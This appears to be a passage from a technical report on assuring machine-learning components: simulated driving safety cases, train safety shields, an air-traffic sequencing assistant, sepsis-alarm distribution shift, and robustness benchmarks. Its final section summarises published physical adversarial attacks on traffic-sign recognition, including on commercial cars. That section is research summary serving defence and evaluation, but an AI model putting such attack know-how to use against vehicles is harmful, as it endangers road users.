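One step in the safety argument is that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. For SMIRK this is true almost by definition, because the simulator is both. For a real car it would probably be the hardest step to prove. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears on their simulated roads unless they put it there, so apart from empty scenery, SMIRK's only non-pedestrian examples were five simple shapes, whereas a real roadside has deer, bins and signposts. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and the shapes shared a much simpler one, so more realistic signatures might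 have changed the results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

The team also left out deliberate attacks because they followed ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that excludes them. Even so, the safety case for one software component on an empty road required 34 pieces of evidence, and a version for city streets would need far more.

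Other researchers have studied some differences between simulated and real driving more than others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, counts 50 studies on the realism of simulated traffic and 12 on the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Some of the methods it covers would suit a system like SMIRK. One group compared a camera-based detector on simulated and real footage, and another placed a real pedestrian in a testbed that mixes real and simulated elements. Researchers have also re-run simulated scenarios on a real vehicle, which would be the most direct check of SMIRK's 25 scenarios.

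### Safety shields on trains

When it is unclear what lies ahead, a train can usually stop, which is a safer fallback than SMIRK's choice between full braking and none. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a train controller built on this principle. The researchers wrote the rules for safe train movements in B, a mathematical language for specifying software, and ran them in simulation alongside an AI model that recognises railway signals from images. The simulation used the model's actual mistakes, whereas their earlier work had assumed fixed probabilities for the AI's errors.

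The rules act as a safety shield, a component that blocks any action it can't confirm as safe. The shield has a map of the signals. If the AI finds no signal at a mapped position, the shield withdraws permission to move and the train stops, so a missed signal causes a delay instead of a collision. The shield wouldn't protect against missing a temporary signal that nobody had added to the map.

The researchers also tried certified control, in which the AI has to support its answer with evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. To their surprise, the shield and the checker together did worse than the shield alone. They suggest this happened because their AI model still missed some signals. The checker may also have rejected correct answers. The researchers seem to have had this problem in mind, because they tested a version in which the checker could not reject stop signals. Discarding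 a correctly recognised stop signal would deprive the train of a critical warning, and would be similar to the error SMIRK's monitor made when it discarded the construction worker.

The train study measured both how often each train stayed safe and how far it could safely travel, because a train could stay safe by never moving. SMIRK's limit on ghost braking has a similar purpose.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. In this project it applied to the movement rules, not to the neural network that read the signals. Proofs about large vision networks are difficult, the National Academies committee explains, because engineers can't easily define in mathematical terms what it means for an image to contain a car. Methods exist for proving that certain very small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer, but they cover few kinds of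 change and don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing for the network itself.

Robust training, which exposes a network to altered or difficult inputs so that it learns to handle them, offers some protection without a proof. The committee reports that on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for image classifiers under attack, the best methods had not got much beyond 70% accuracy. That accuracy is real progress on the benchmark, but it is far too low for a signal reader without a shield.

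### Driverless trains and the assumption of independence

Designers can also add a second detector in case the first misses something. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies this to unstaffed freight trains. Its redundant design has a lower probability of failure because the detection channels fail independently.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each of two channels misses 1% of obstacles. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle with probability:

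0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one obstacle in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as fog, which defeats both at once. The probability becomes:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

The train now misses about eleven obstacles in 10,000, although neither channel has got worse. Two camera systems trained on the same images would be especially likely to fail together. A camera and a laser scanner should fail together less often, but bad weather can affect both. Engineers can measure this by running both channels on the same recordings and counting how often they miss the same obstacle. Until they do, the low figure rests on an untested assumption that the channels fail independently.

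The German safe.trAIn project aimed to build a full safety case for a driverless regional train on open track, where people and animals can get in front of it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the project to illustrate a way of organising the evidence. Engineers start with a known weakness of machine learning and turn it into goals, then into verifiable requirements. They choose measurements and countermeasures to show that the system meets them.

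The illustration covers three technical weaknesses, which are wrong labels in the training data, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. For wrong labels, a requirement might limit how often annotators can label a person beside the track as a bush, and an audit of a random sample could provide the evidence. The procedure connects each weakness to checks that an approval authority can follow. However, it is a paper exercise that covers only part of the problem, so it doesn't show whether the train would detect more obstacles.

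An authority approving a driverless train also needs to know how many obstacles its vision system must detect. EU rules allow a simplified approval if the system's functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces, but there was little published data on how well drivers detect obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distance to the obstacle, from controlled experiments that varied the train's speed, the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and the type of train protection system.

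This gives engineers a far better basis for a pass mark than a figure from a guidance document. They could test an AI system under the same conditions and compare it with the drivers case by case. Matching the average wouldn't be enough if the AI did better with large, bright obstacles and worse with small, dark ones. Tagiew and Balaji also note that the technology replaces only some of the driver's mental work. A driver might smell smoke or notice an odd vibration, and an obstacle test would not measure the loss of those abilities.

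### Sequencing aircraft at Alicante

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante Airport in Spain. A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds each arriving aircraft will take to land. A conventional optimisation program then works out the order, and ISA displays any change with a short explanation. For example, if an aircraft is approaching too fast, ISA may place it ahead of a departure. The controller can follow the advice or ignore it.

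Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, used ISA to illustrate an assessment method developed with the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. They rated each of seven areas, including safety, efficiency and liability, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Where the evidence was inconclusive, they gave an area more than one rating.

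Two one-day exercises found a good deal. In one, seven people went through ISA's operation using a list of prompts for possible deviations, and identified changes to the display and to controllers' training. In the other, six people checked ISA against 95 requirements for usability and human performance. A much longer exercise consisted of eight sessions with tower controllers in a realistic simulator. With preparation and analysis, it took about 90 days and eight people, but it revealed problems that appear only when somebody uses the tool under time pressure.

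ISA's explanations, for example, show people why the system gave a particular answer, and range from a short headline to a detailed account for analysts. Controllers liked how clear they were, but some arrived too late to be useful, because a controller with an aircraft on final approach can't wait for an explanation. The team recommended earlier explanations and faster updates.

The controller is supposed to catch ISA's mistakes, but the sessions did not test this, so nobody yet knows how often controllers would notice bad advice in time. Stroeve and colleagues list planting wrong advice in the simulator as a future improvement, and they describe how an error could develop. In their example, ISA predicts that an arrival will land later than it does and moves a departure ahead of it. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who clears the departure late. By then the arriving aircraft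 is close, and its crew has to abandon the landing.

ISA's training data are another reason for doubt, because the arrival model learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations and may do badly in unusual winds or with military aircraft that fly unusual speed profiles. Tests in another simulator can't show whether the model will. Stroeve and colleagues recommend training and checking it on real traffic, and having ISA display the certainty of its advice.

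At ISA's last design stage, safety, resilience, human factors and accountability were rated between tolerable and acceptable. Responsibility and liability could still be unacceptable, partly because a controller who followed bad advice might be legally liable for the result. The developers accepted all the recommendations. ISA was not ready to move up to the readiness level for testing in a working control tower, and Alicante has not put it into operation.

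The ratings are expert judgements that Stroeve and colleagues call illustrative. They chose ISA partly because they had good access to the project, and they haven't compared their method with others. Their list of faults is therefore more convincing than any claim that their method finds faults better than others do. The method also excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use.

### Missing data and the two professions

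None of these teams had all the real-world data they needed. SMIRK's developers used synthetic pedestrians, ISA was trained on simulated flights, and regulators lacked published measurements of train drivers. According to the National Academies committee, much of the problem arises because dangerous events are rare and hard to record, so developers often have to simulate them. The shortage is especially serious for machine learning because the data also define what the component should do. A vision network is given examples instead of the written specification a safety engineer expects, and the committee notes that these examples can never include every combination of inputs.

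The same shortage affects monitors for unfamiliar inputs. According to the committee, networks learn only the features that help with their training task or that vary in their training data. If a new object differs in some other respect, the monitor may accept it as familiar. SMIRK's monitor made the opposite error with the construction worker, and a larger collection of pedestrians could have exposed that error earlier. The committee finds a similar weakness in programs that check whether a vehicle is still within its operational design domain. If such a program uses machine learning to judge the fog, it too will sometimes be wrong.

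Sharing data would help, but SMIRK's developers found it surprisingly difficult. None of the partners offered to host the 185 GB of images long-term, and AI Sweden, a national non-profit, agreed to do it only after lengthy negotiations. Companies were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability. The team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues accept weakens their study. Companies with real cars on the road have more to lose, and probably even less reason to publish their failures.

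According to Stroeve and colleagues, the committee's other main finding was that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures. The committee concluded that using machine learning safely in critical systems requires research to close these gaps, along with new standards, regulations and ways of testing.

The term "false positive" caused confusion within the SMIRK team. The machine-learning specialists counted the detection of a real child as a false positive if the box around her was badly drawn, while anyone thinking about the car took the term to mean braking for something that wasn't there. Newcomers found it hard to see how a detected pedestrian could ever be a false positive, and the team spent substantial time reaching a common understanding. They eventually kept "false positive" for the detector's errors and used "ghost braking"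 for the car's.

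## Failures caused by data that differ from the test data

SMIRK's monitor probably rejected the construction worker because his clothes were unfamiliar. Similar failures have occurred in hospitals with real patients. In the best-documented case, hundreds of American hospitals were using an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, when researchers found that it performed much worse than its vendor had reported. Distribution shift was probably part of the cause, but the vendor had also tested the alarm against the wrong target, which more varied data would not have fixed.

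### Kinds of shift, shortcuts and labels

Let x stand for what a model receives, such as a patient's temperature and blood results, and y for the outcome it should predict, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. There are two ways to write the probability of meeting a particular combination:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given those inputs, and P(x | y) is the probability of those inputs given the outcome. Any of these can change between test and use:

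- Inputs. P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. A hospital opens a cancer ward, and the model starts to receive many more patients with abnormal blood counts. The right answer for each patient hasn't changed, but the model has had little practice with such patients.
- Frequency of outcomes. P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, which is label shift. Sepsis becomes half as common, though septic patients look just as they did before. The model catches the same share of them, but more of its alarms are false.
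- The relation between inputs and outcomes. P(y | x) changes, which is concept shift. Surgeons begin giving antibiotics to everyone before an operation, so a patient on antibiotics is less likely to have an infection than the model has learned to expect.

A move to a new hospital can easily bring all of these at once.

A model can also be less useful than expected when the data have hardly changed, because it may have learned a shortcut, a clue that accompanies the right answer in the data but doesn't help with the actual job. For example, doctors order a blood culture when they suspect sepsis, so a model can score well by detecting the order, but its prediction then adds nothing to what the doctors already think.

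The other possibility is that the labels, the answers recorded as correct in the data, don't match what the hospital wants to detect. If a developer counts every patient billed for sepsis, but the hospital wants to find every patient with an infection and failing organs, the developer's score measures something the hospital didn't ask for. Both possibilities are failures of construct validity and can be present from the day the developer designs the test.

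### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic patient record software to more than half of US hospitals. Its first sepsis model combined facts from a patient's record into a risk score that was updated every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on data from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

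Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis (67%), yet it raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total.

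Staff had often recognised sepsis without the model. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the septic patients the model missed received timely antibiotics. The model did flag 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients in live use.

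The complaint about the threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alerts, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The complaint about tuning was more reasonable, and hospitals did tune the next version. Staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerted hospitalizations for each of the 183 patients.

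Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality among 11,500 patients. Other changes in care could account for the reduction, but mortality, unlike the AUC, is what hospitals ultimately care about.

### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Much of the disagreement came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used cases billed as sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill for it. Epic had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. So Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

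The Michigan researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if they had a sepsis diagnosis code and showed signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That seems fair, since both AUCs can be correct for what they measure. But hospitals use an alarm to detect sepsis before staff would notice it, and the Michigan definition is much closer to that use.

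The comparison can't show how much of the drop in AUC came from the labels, because the patients and the years changed too. But a change in how common sepsis is can't explain the drop by itself, because the AUC measures how often a septic patient is scored higher than a patient without sepsis, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

### Scores before and after doctors acted

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that kept the hospital and the model the same and changed only which risk scores counted. The study used scores that Epic's software had produced for 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria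 for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis, which would mean the model is using a shortcut. Another possible explanation is that patients get sicker as sepsis develops, so any model should do better later on, even one that uses only pulse and temperature. Retraining the model without information about tests and treatments would separate the two explanations better than changing the cut-off time does. Which one is right makes little difference to a doctor, because either way the model performs well only after doctors already suspect sepsis.

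### Why most of the alerts were false

The base rate is how common the event to be detected is among all cases. Together with two properties of an alarm, it determines the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of other cases that don't:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

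Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the Michigan figures as 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations, so in 1,000 hospitalizations, 70 patients have sepsis and the model catches 23 of them. It also raises 158 false alerts among the other 930, which means 23 of its 181 alerts, or 12.7%, are correct. The unrounded counts give 12.1% (843 of 6,971 alerts). Staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

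Better sensitivity alone would not have solved the problem. If the model had caught all 70 patients and still raised 158 false alerts, about 69% of its alerts would have been wrong. The false alerts come from the large group without sepsis, and that group grows as the base rate falls:

| Base rate | Correct alerts at Michigan's 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity | Correct alerts at 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity |
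|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12.7% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 23% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

At a base rate of 1%, the Michigan figures mean 51 false alerts for every correct one. Even the better detector gives about 67 false alerts per correct one when the event occurs once in a thousand cases. The same problem affects a filter that detects dangerous requests to a chatbot. Nearly all its alerts may be correct on a test set in which half the requests are dangerous, but nearly all may be wrong in use, where such requests are much rarer.

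The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who don't have sepsis, was 95% at Michigan. That is only two percentage points better than declaring every patient free of sepsis, which would have been right 93% of the time.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when the base rate changes, but in real patients they can change too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's second model at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet only 14% of alerts for the older group were correct, against 23% for the younger group. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, alerts for the older group would have been correct far more often than alerts for the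 younger group. But specificity was only 68% in older patients, compared with 99% in younger ones, because older people with several illnesses often look septic when they are not.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A hospital therefore can't use its own sepsis rate and another hospital's results to work out how many false alerts it will get.

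### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis:

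| Site | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version, which kept running in the background, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The second version did better at every site. It mostly kept its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

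The base rate still has a large effect. MetroHealth had a third as many false alarms per non-septic patient as Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. If MetroHealth had kept its specificity but had Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of its alerts would have been correct. MetroHealth's choice of threshold also mattered, because it would have had many more false alerts if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14 instead of working out its own.

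This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. One likely reason is that both used the same label. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic developed the second version with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the same definition. But the second version also had a new algorithm and local tuning, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

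Under the shared definition, an infection counts as suspected only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics, so failing to flag a patient whose sepsis nobody treats doesn't count as a miss. Alerts could also prompt doctors to place those orders, which would make the alerts look more accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates after the switch stayed in line with earlier years, so this effect was probably not large.

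They also left out patients who became septic within the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. It isn't obvious that they should count, since an alarm has little time to help someone who arrives already septic, but a hospital should know that the 60% excludes them.

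Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations, with its scores hidden from staff. They first calculated the AUC the usual way, using one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they looked at each hour separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

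The hourly method is closer to what a nurse sees, because she doesn't know in advance when a patient will become septic. Its score depends on how far ahead the researchers look, and tuned versions have done better on similar measures, so 0.62 doesn't show how well the product works overall. But it does show that a system with a good AUC for patients can still be a tiresome alarm. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy, lowered the AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because early false alerts silenced the alarm just when some patients were about to become septic.

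By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University in North Carolina built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Duke had trained the model on patients from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

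It isn't clear whether this is better or worse than at Duke, because Valan, Prakash and colleagues' preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the original AUC as 0.88 and 0.94 for two tests at Duke but as 0.83 elsewhere. Any drop was much smaller than the one from Epic's reported figures to the 0.63 found at Michigan.

The labels are the most likely explanation. Duke's team had defined sepsis by a rule that a computer can apply to clinical records. The rule required at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage, all within set periods. Valan and colleagues applied a similar rule in Ohio, so differences in billing or in how diagnoses were written could not change which patients counted as having sepsis. They also stopped counting scores once a patient met the criteria.

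The setting may also have helped. Valan and colleagues tested only emergency departments and only the first 36 hours of each visit, and Epic's second version also did better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. The patient mix also differed. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports sepsis in over 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department, whereas the Ohio figure of 3.4% covers all visits, including those of people who went home within hours. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, so many such visits raise the AUC without improving the difficult decisions. Valan and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

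The model may also be using a shortcut. Its inputs include medicines given during the visit, and a doctor may order a culture some time before the patient meets all three criteria, so some of the scores may reflect what the doctor already suspected. Repeating Michigan's comparison of scores before and after the first culture order would help settle this.

Sepsis Watch and Epic's second version are closer in how often their alerts are correct than their reputations suggest. At 60% sensitivity, 16% to 24% of Sepsis Watch's alerts in Ohio would have been correct, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's model at its four sites. The comparison is rough because the definitions and patients differ, but it suggests that most of a model's alerts can be false even when the model transfers well. The Ohio study used old records, so it couldn't show whether the alerts would have changed anyone's treatment.

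### How laboratories measure robustness to shift

Few developers can test a model at several hospitals, so researchers have built cheaper substitutes. Some damage the test data artificially. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, adds noise and other corruptions to a standard set of photographs. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can attribute any drop in accuracy to it. But they also choose the corruptions, and a model may encounter quite different data in use.

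Another method is to collect shifts that occurred naturally. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which each example carries a record of where it came from, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. They treat the data as a mixture of such sources:

P = Σ q(d) × P(d)

Here P(d) is the distribution of data from source d, and q(d) is that source's share of the data. In some WILDS tests, the model is tested on sources absent from training. For instance, it is trained to recognise tumours on tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested on slides from another. In other tests the sources are familiar but their shares change, and researchers usually score the model on the source where it does worst. One model identified land use from satellite images with 55% accuracy in the Americas and 33% in Africa. An overall average would have hidden this difference,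 much as SMIRK's overall miss rate hid its failure to detect the construction worker.

*Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets that change over time, which makes it useful to a hospital that worries more about using a model for five years than about moving it to another site.

Koh and colleagues found that standard training gave substantially lower accuracy on data from new sources in all ten WILDS datasets. This was partly because they selected datasets with large drops. They left out several realistic shifts that caused little or no drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. WILDS is therefore useful for comparing methods on difficult shifts, but it can't show how often real-world shifts lower accuracy.

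Even a rise in accuracy on new data is not proof of robustness, since a model that is better in general will usually do better on the new data too. Researchers therefore compare its accuracy on the new data with what its original test score predicts. They take a range of ordinary models, fit a line through their scores on both tests, and calculate:

effective robustness = actual accuracy on new data − accuracy predicted from the original test

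Suppose that ordinary models with 80% on the original test get 65% on the new data, and those with 90% get 77%. A new training method produces a model with 85% on the original test and 72% on the new data, seven points more than the 80% models get there. But a line through the ordinary models' scores predicts 71% for any model that scores 85% on the original test, so only one point counts as effective robustness. A hospital that wants the most accurate model should still look at the 72%, while the one point matters for a researcher's claim to have solved the problem of distribution shift.

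### Whether gains on artificial corruptions carried over

In the research that Koh and colleagues cite, mostly from 2020, gains on artificial corruptions often failed to carry over. Some image models performed well on corrupted images but badly on photographs from a different collection. One training method improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. However, models trained on artificially blurred pictures did better on naturally blurry photographs, which suggests that such training helps when the artificial damage resembles the natural kind.

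Early methods designed for natural shifts did not do much better. Koh and colleagues tested existing ones on the WILDS benchmark, and the models still performed worse on data from new sources than on data from familiar ones. These results are old and come from much smaller models than the ones companies sell today, so they may not hold for current systems.

The sepsis studies of 2025 and 2026 provide newer evidence about natural shifts, but none tested artificial corruptions. The performance of Epic's second version varied considerably between hospitals, even after each had tuned it. Tuning may still have helped, since Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally trained version reached an hourly AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the untuned version at their own hospitals. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. The improvements over the first version came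 with changes to the model, its labels and its local data, and none of the studies attributes them to training on corrupted inputs.

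## Laboratory attacks compared with attacks on working systems

An attacker chooses inputs to make a system fail, whereas nobody chose the patients at a new hospital to make the sepsis alarm fail. Researchers therefore score robustness to attack by the worst case they can find. Altered traffic signs are a good check on these scores because researchers have tried them on models on their own, on simulated driving systems and on commercial cars. Older attacks succeeded much less often on the cars than expected, but a newer one worked nearly every time.

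### How laboratories score robustness to attack

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the usual laboratory test, the attacker may change each input only within a fixed limit, and the model gets credit for an input only if its answer stays right under every permitted change:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min correct(xᵢ + d), over all changes d no larger than ε

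Here n is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one of them, d is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on that change. The function "correct" equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an input scores 0 if any change within the limit makes the model answer wrongly. If a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and testers find such a change for 30 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 60%.

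*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives 8/255 as the standard limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An attack may change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. In robust training, an attack program searches within the same limit for the change that increases the model's error most, and the developer then adjusts the model to reduce that error.

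Testers can't try every permitted change to an input, so unless there is a mathematical proof, a published score is the accuracy under the worst changes they found, and a better attack can only lower it. Most laboratory attacks search for these changes with gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. Some defences blocked this search without fixing the errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and got past seven. Talluri describes a 2020 re-test of more than 50 defended models, which found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points.

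### What the score leaves out

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that it was unclear how this definition applied to real deployments. One difficulty is that someone altering an object with tape doesn't have to stay within the limit of 8 steps per pixel. A model that resists small pixel changes may also fail against a rotation or a blur. In one study that Talluri summarises, researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they scored each model on the attack that was most effective against it, the models did worse than random guessing.

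The score is also an average, and attackers can often pick their input. Suppose a document checker has a robust accuracy of 70%, so a harmful change exists for 30% of documents. A fraudster with ten unrelated documents has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of having at least one for which such a change exists.

Other omissions make the score too pessimistic. The attacker usually has full knowledge of the model, as in many of the sign attacks listed in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), and faces no penalty for slow or failed attempts. The test also omits the rest of the product, which may ignore a wrong answer or correct it a moment later.

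### Altered signs in the laboratory

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes altering a real stop sign so that a neural network classified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

A few months later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used detectors on the same group's images and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The original experiment had attacked a classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a whole street scene and seldom draws an exact box around it. An attacker's pattern would have to keep working as the box shifted and the sign grew larger in the image.

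Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a successful attack on a detector, but were careful not to call detectors immune. In December 2017, three of them demonstrated such an attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, though they had to change the sign a good deal. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and claimed to be the first to do so.

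An attack can fool a detector without making the car run a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, using published attacks meant to hide stop signs from detectors. They filmed printed signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector missed them. They then put those miss rates into a simulator running a complete driving system. The strongest attack made its detector miss the sign 71% of the time, yet the simulated car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

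The reason was mostly timing. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign well from further away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames. The tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake. The simulator may have made tracking a little too easy, because it dropped detections at random. Real detectors probably miss the sign in several consecutive frames, which makes it harder to track.

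Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracking, and the violation rate rose by around 70%. The earlier rate had been zero because those attacks targeted only the detector. Some driving functions are easier to disrupt. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which altered road surfaces made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

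### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested commercial sign-recognition systems against published attacks. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of these systems, but this did not generalise, and overall the attacks did much worse than expected.

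A driver whose car has one of the vulnerable functions can therefore still be at risk, even if the overall success rate of attacks is low. The results may also go out of date, because a software update can change how a car behaves.

One product feature that Wang and co-authors examined is a memory for signs. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign on record even if later frames don't show it. This affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed throughout the approach, while one who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there may need to succeed only once. If h is the chance of hiding the sign in one look, a is the chance of faking one, and the car takes k independent looks, then:

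chance of hiding a sign = hᵏ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With 20 looks, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds against the whole system only 12% of the time, while an attack that fakes a sign in 10% of looks succeeds 88% of the time. Real looks aren't independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, a laboratory score per image would rank the two attacks in the wrong order. SMIRK's monitor had a similar memory for rejected objects.

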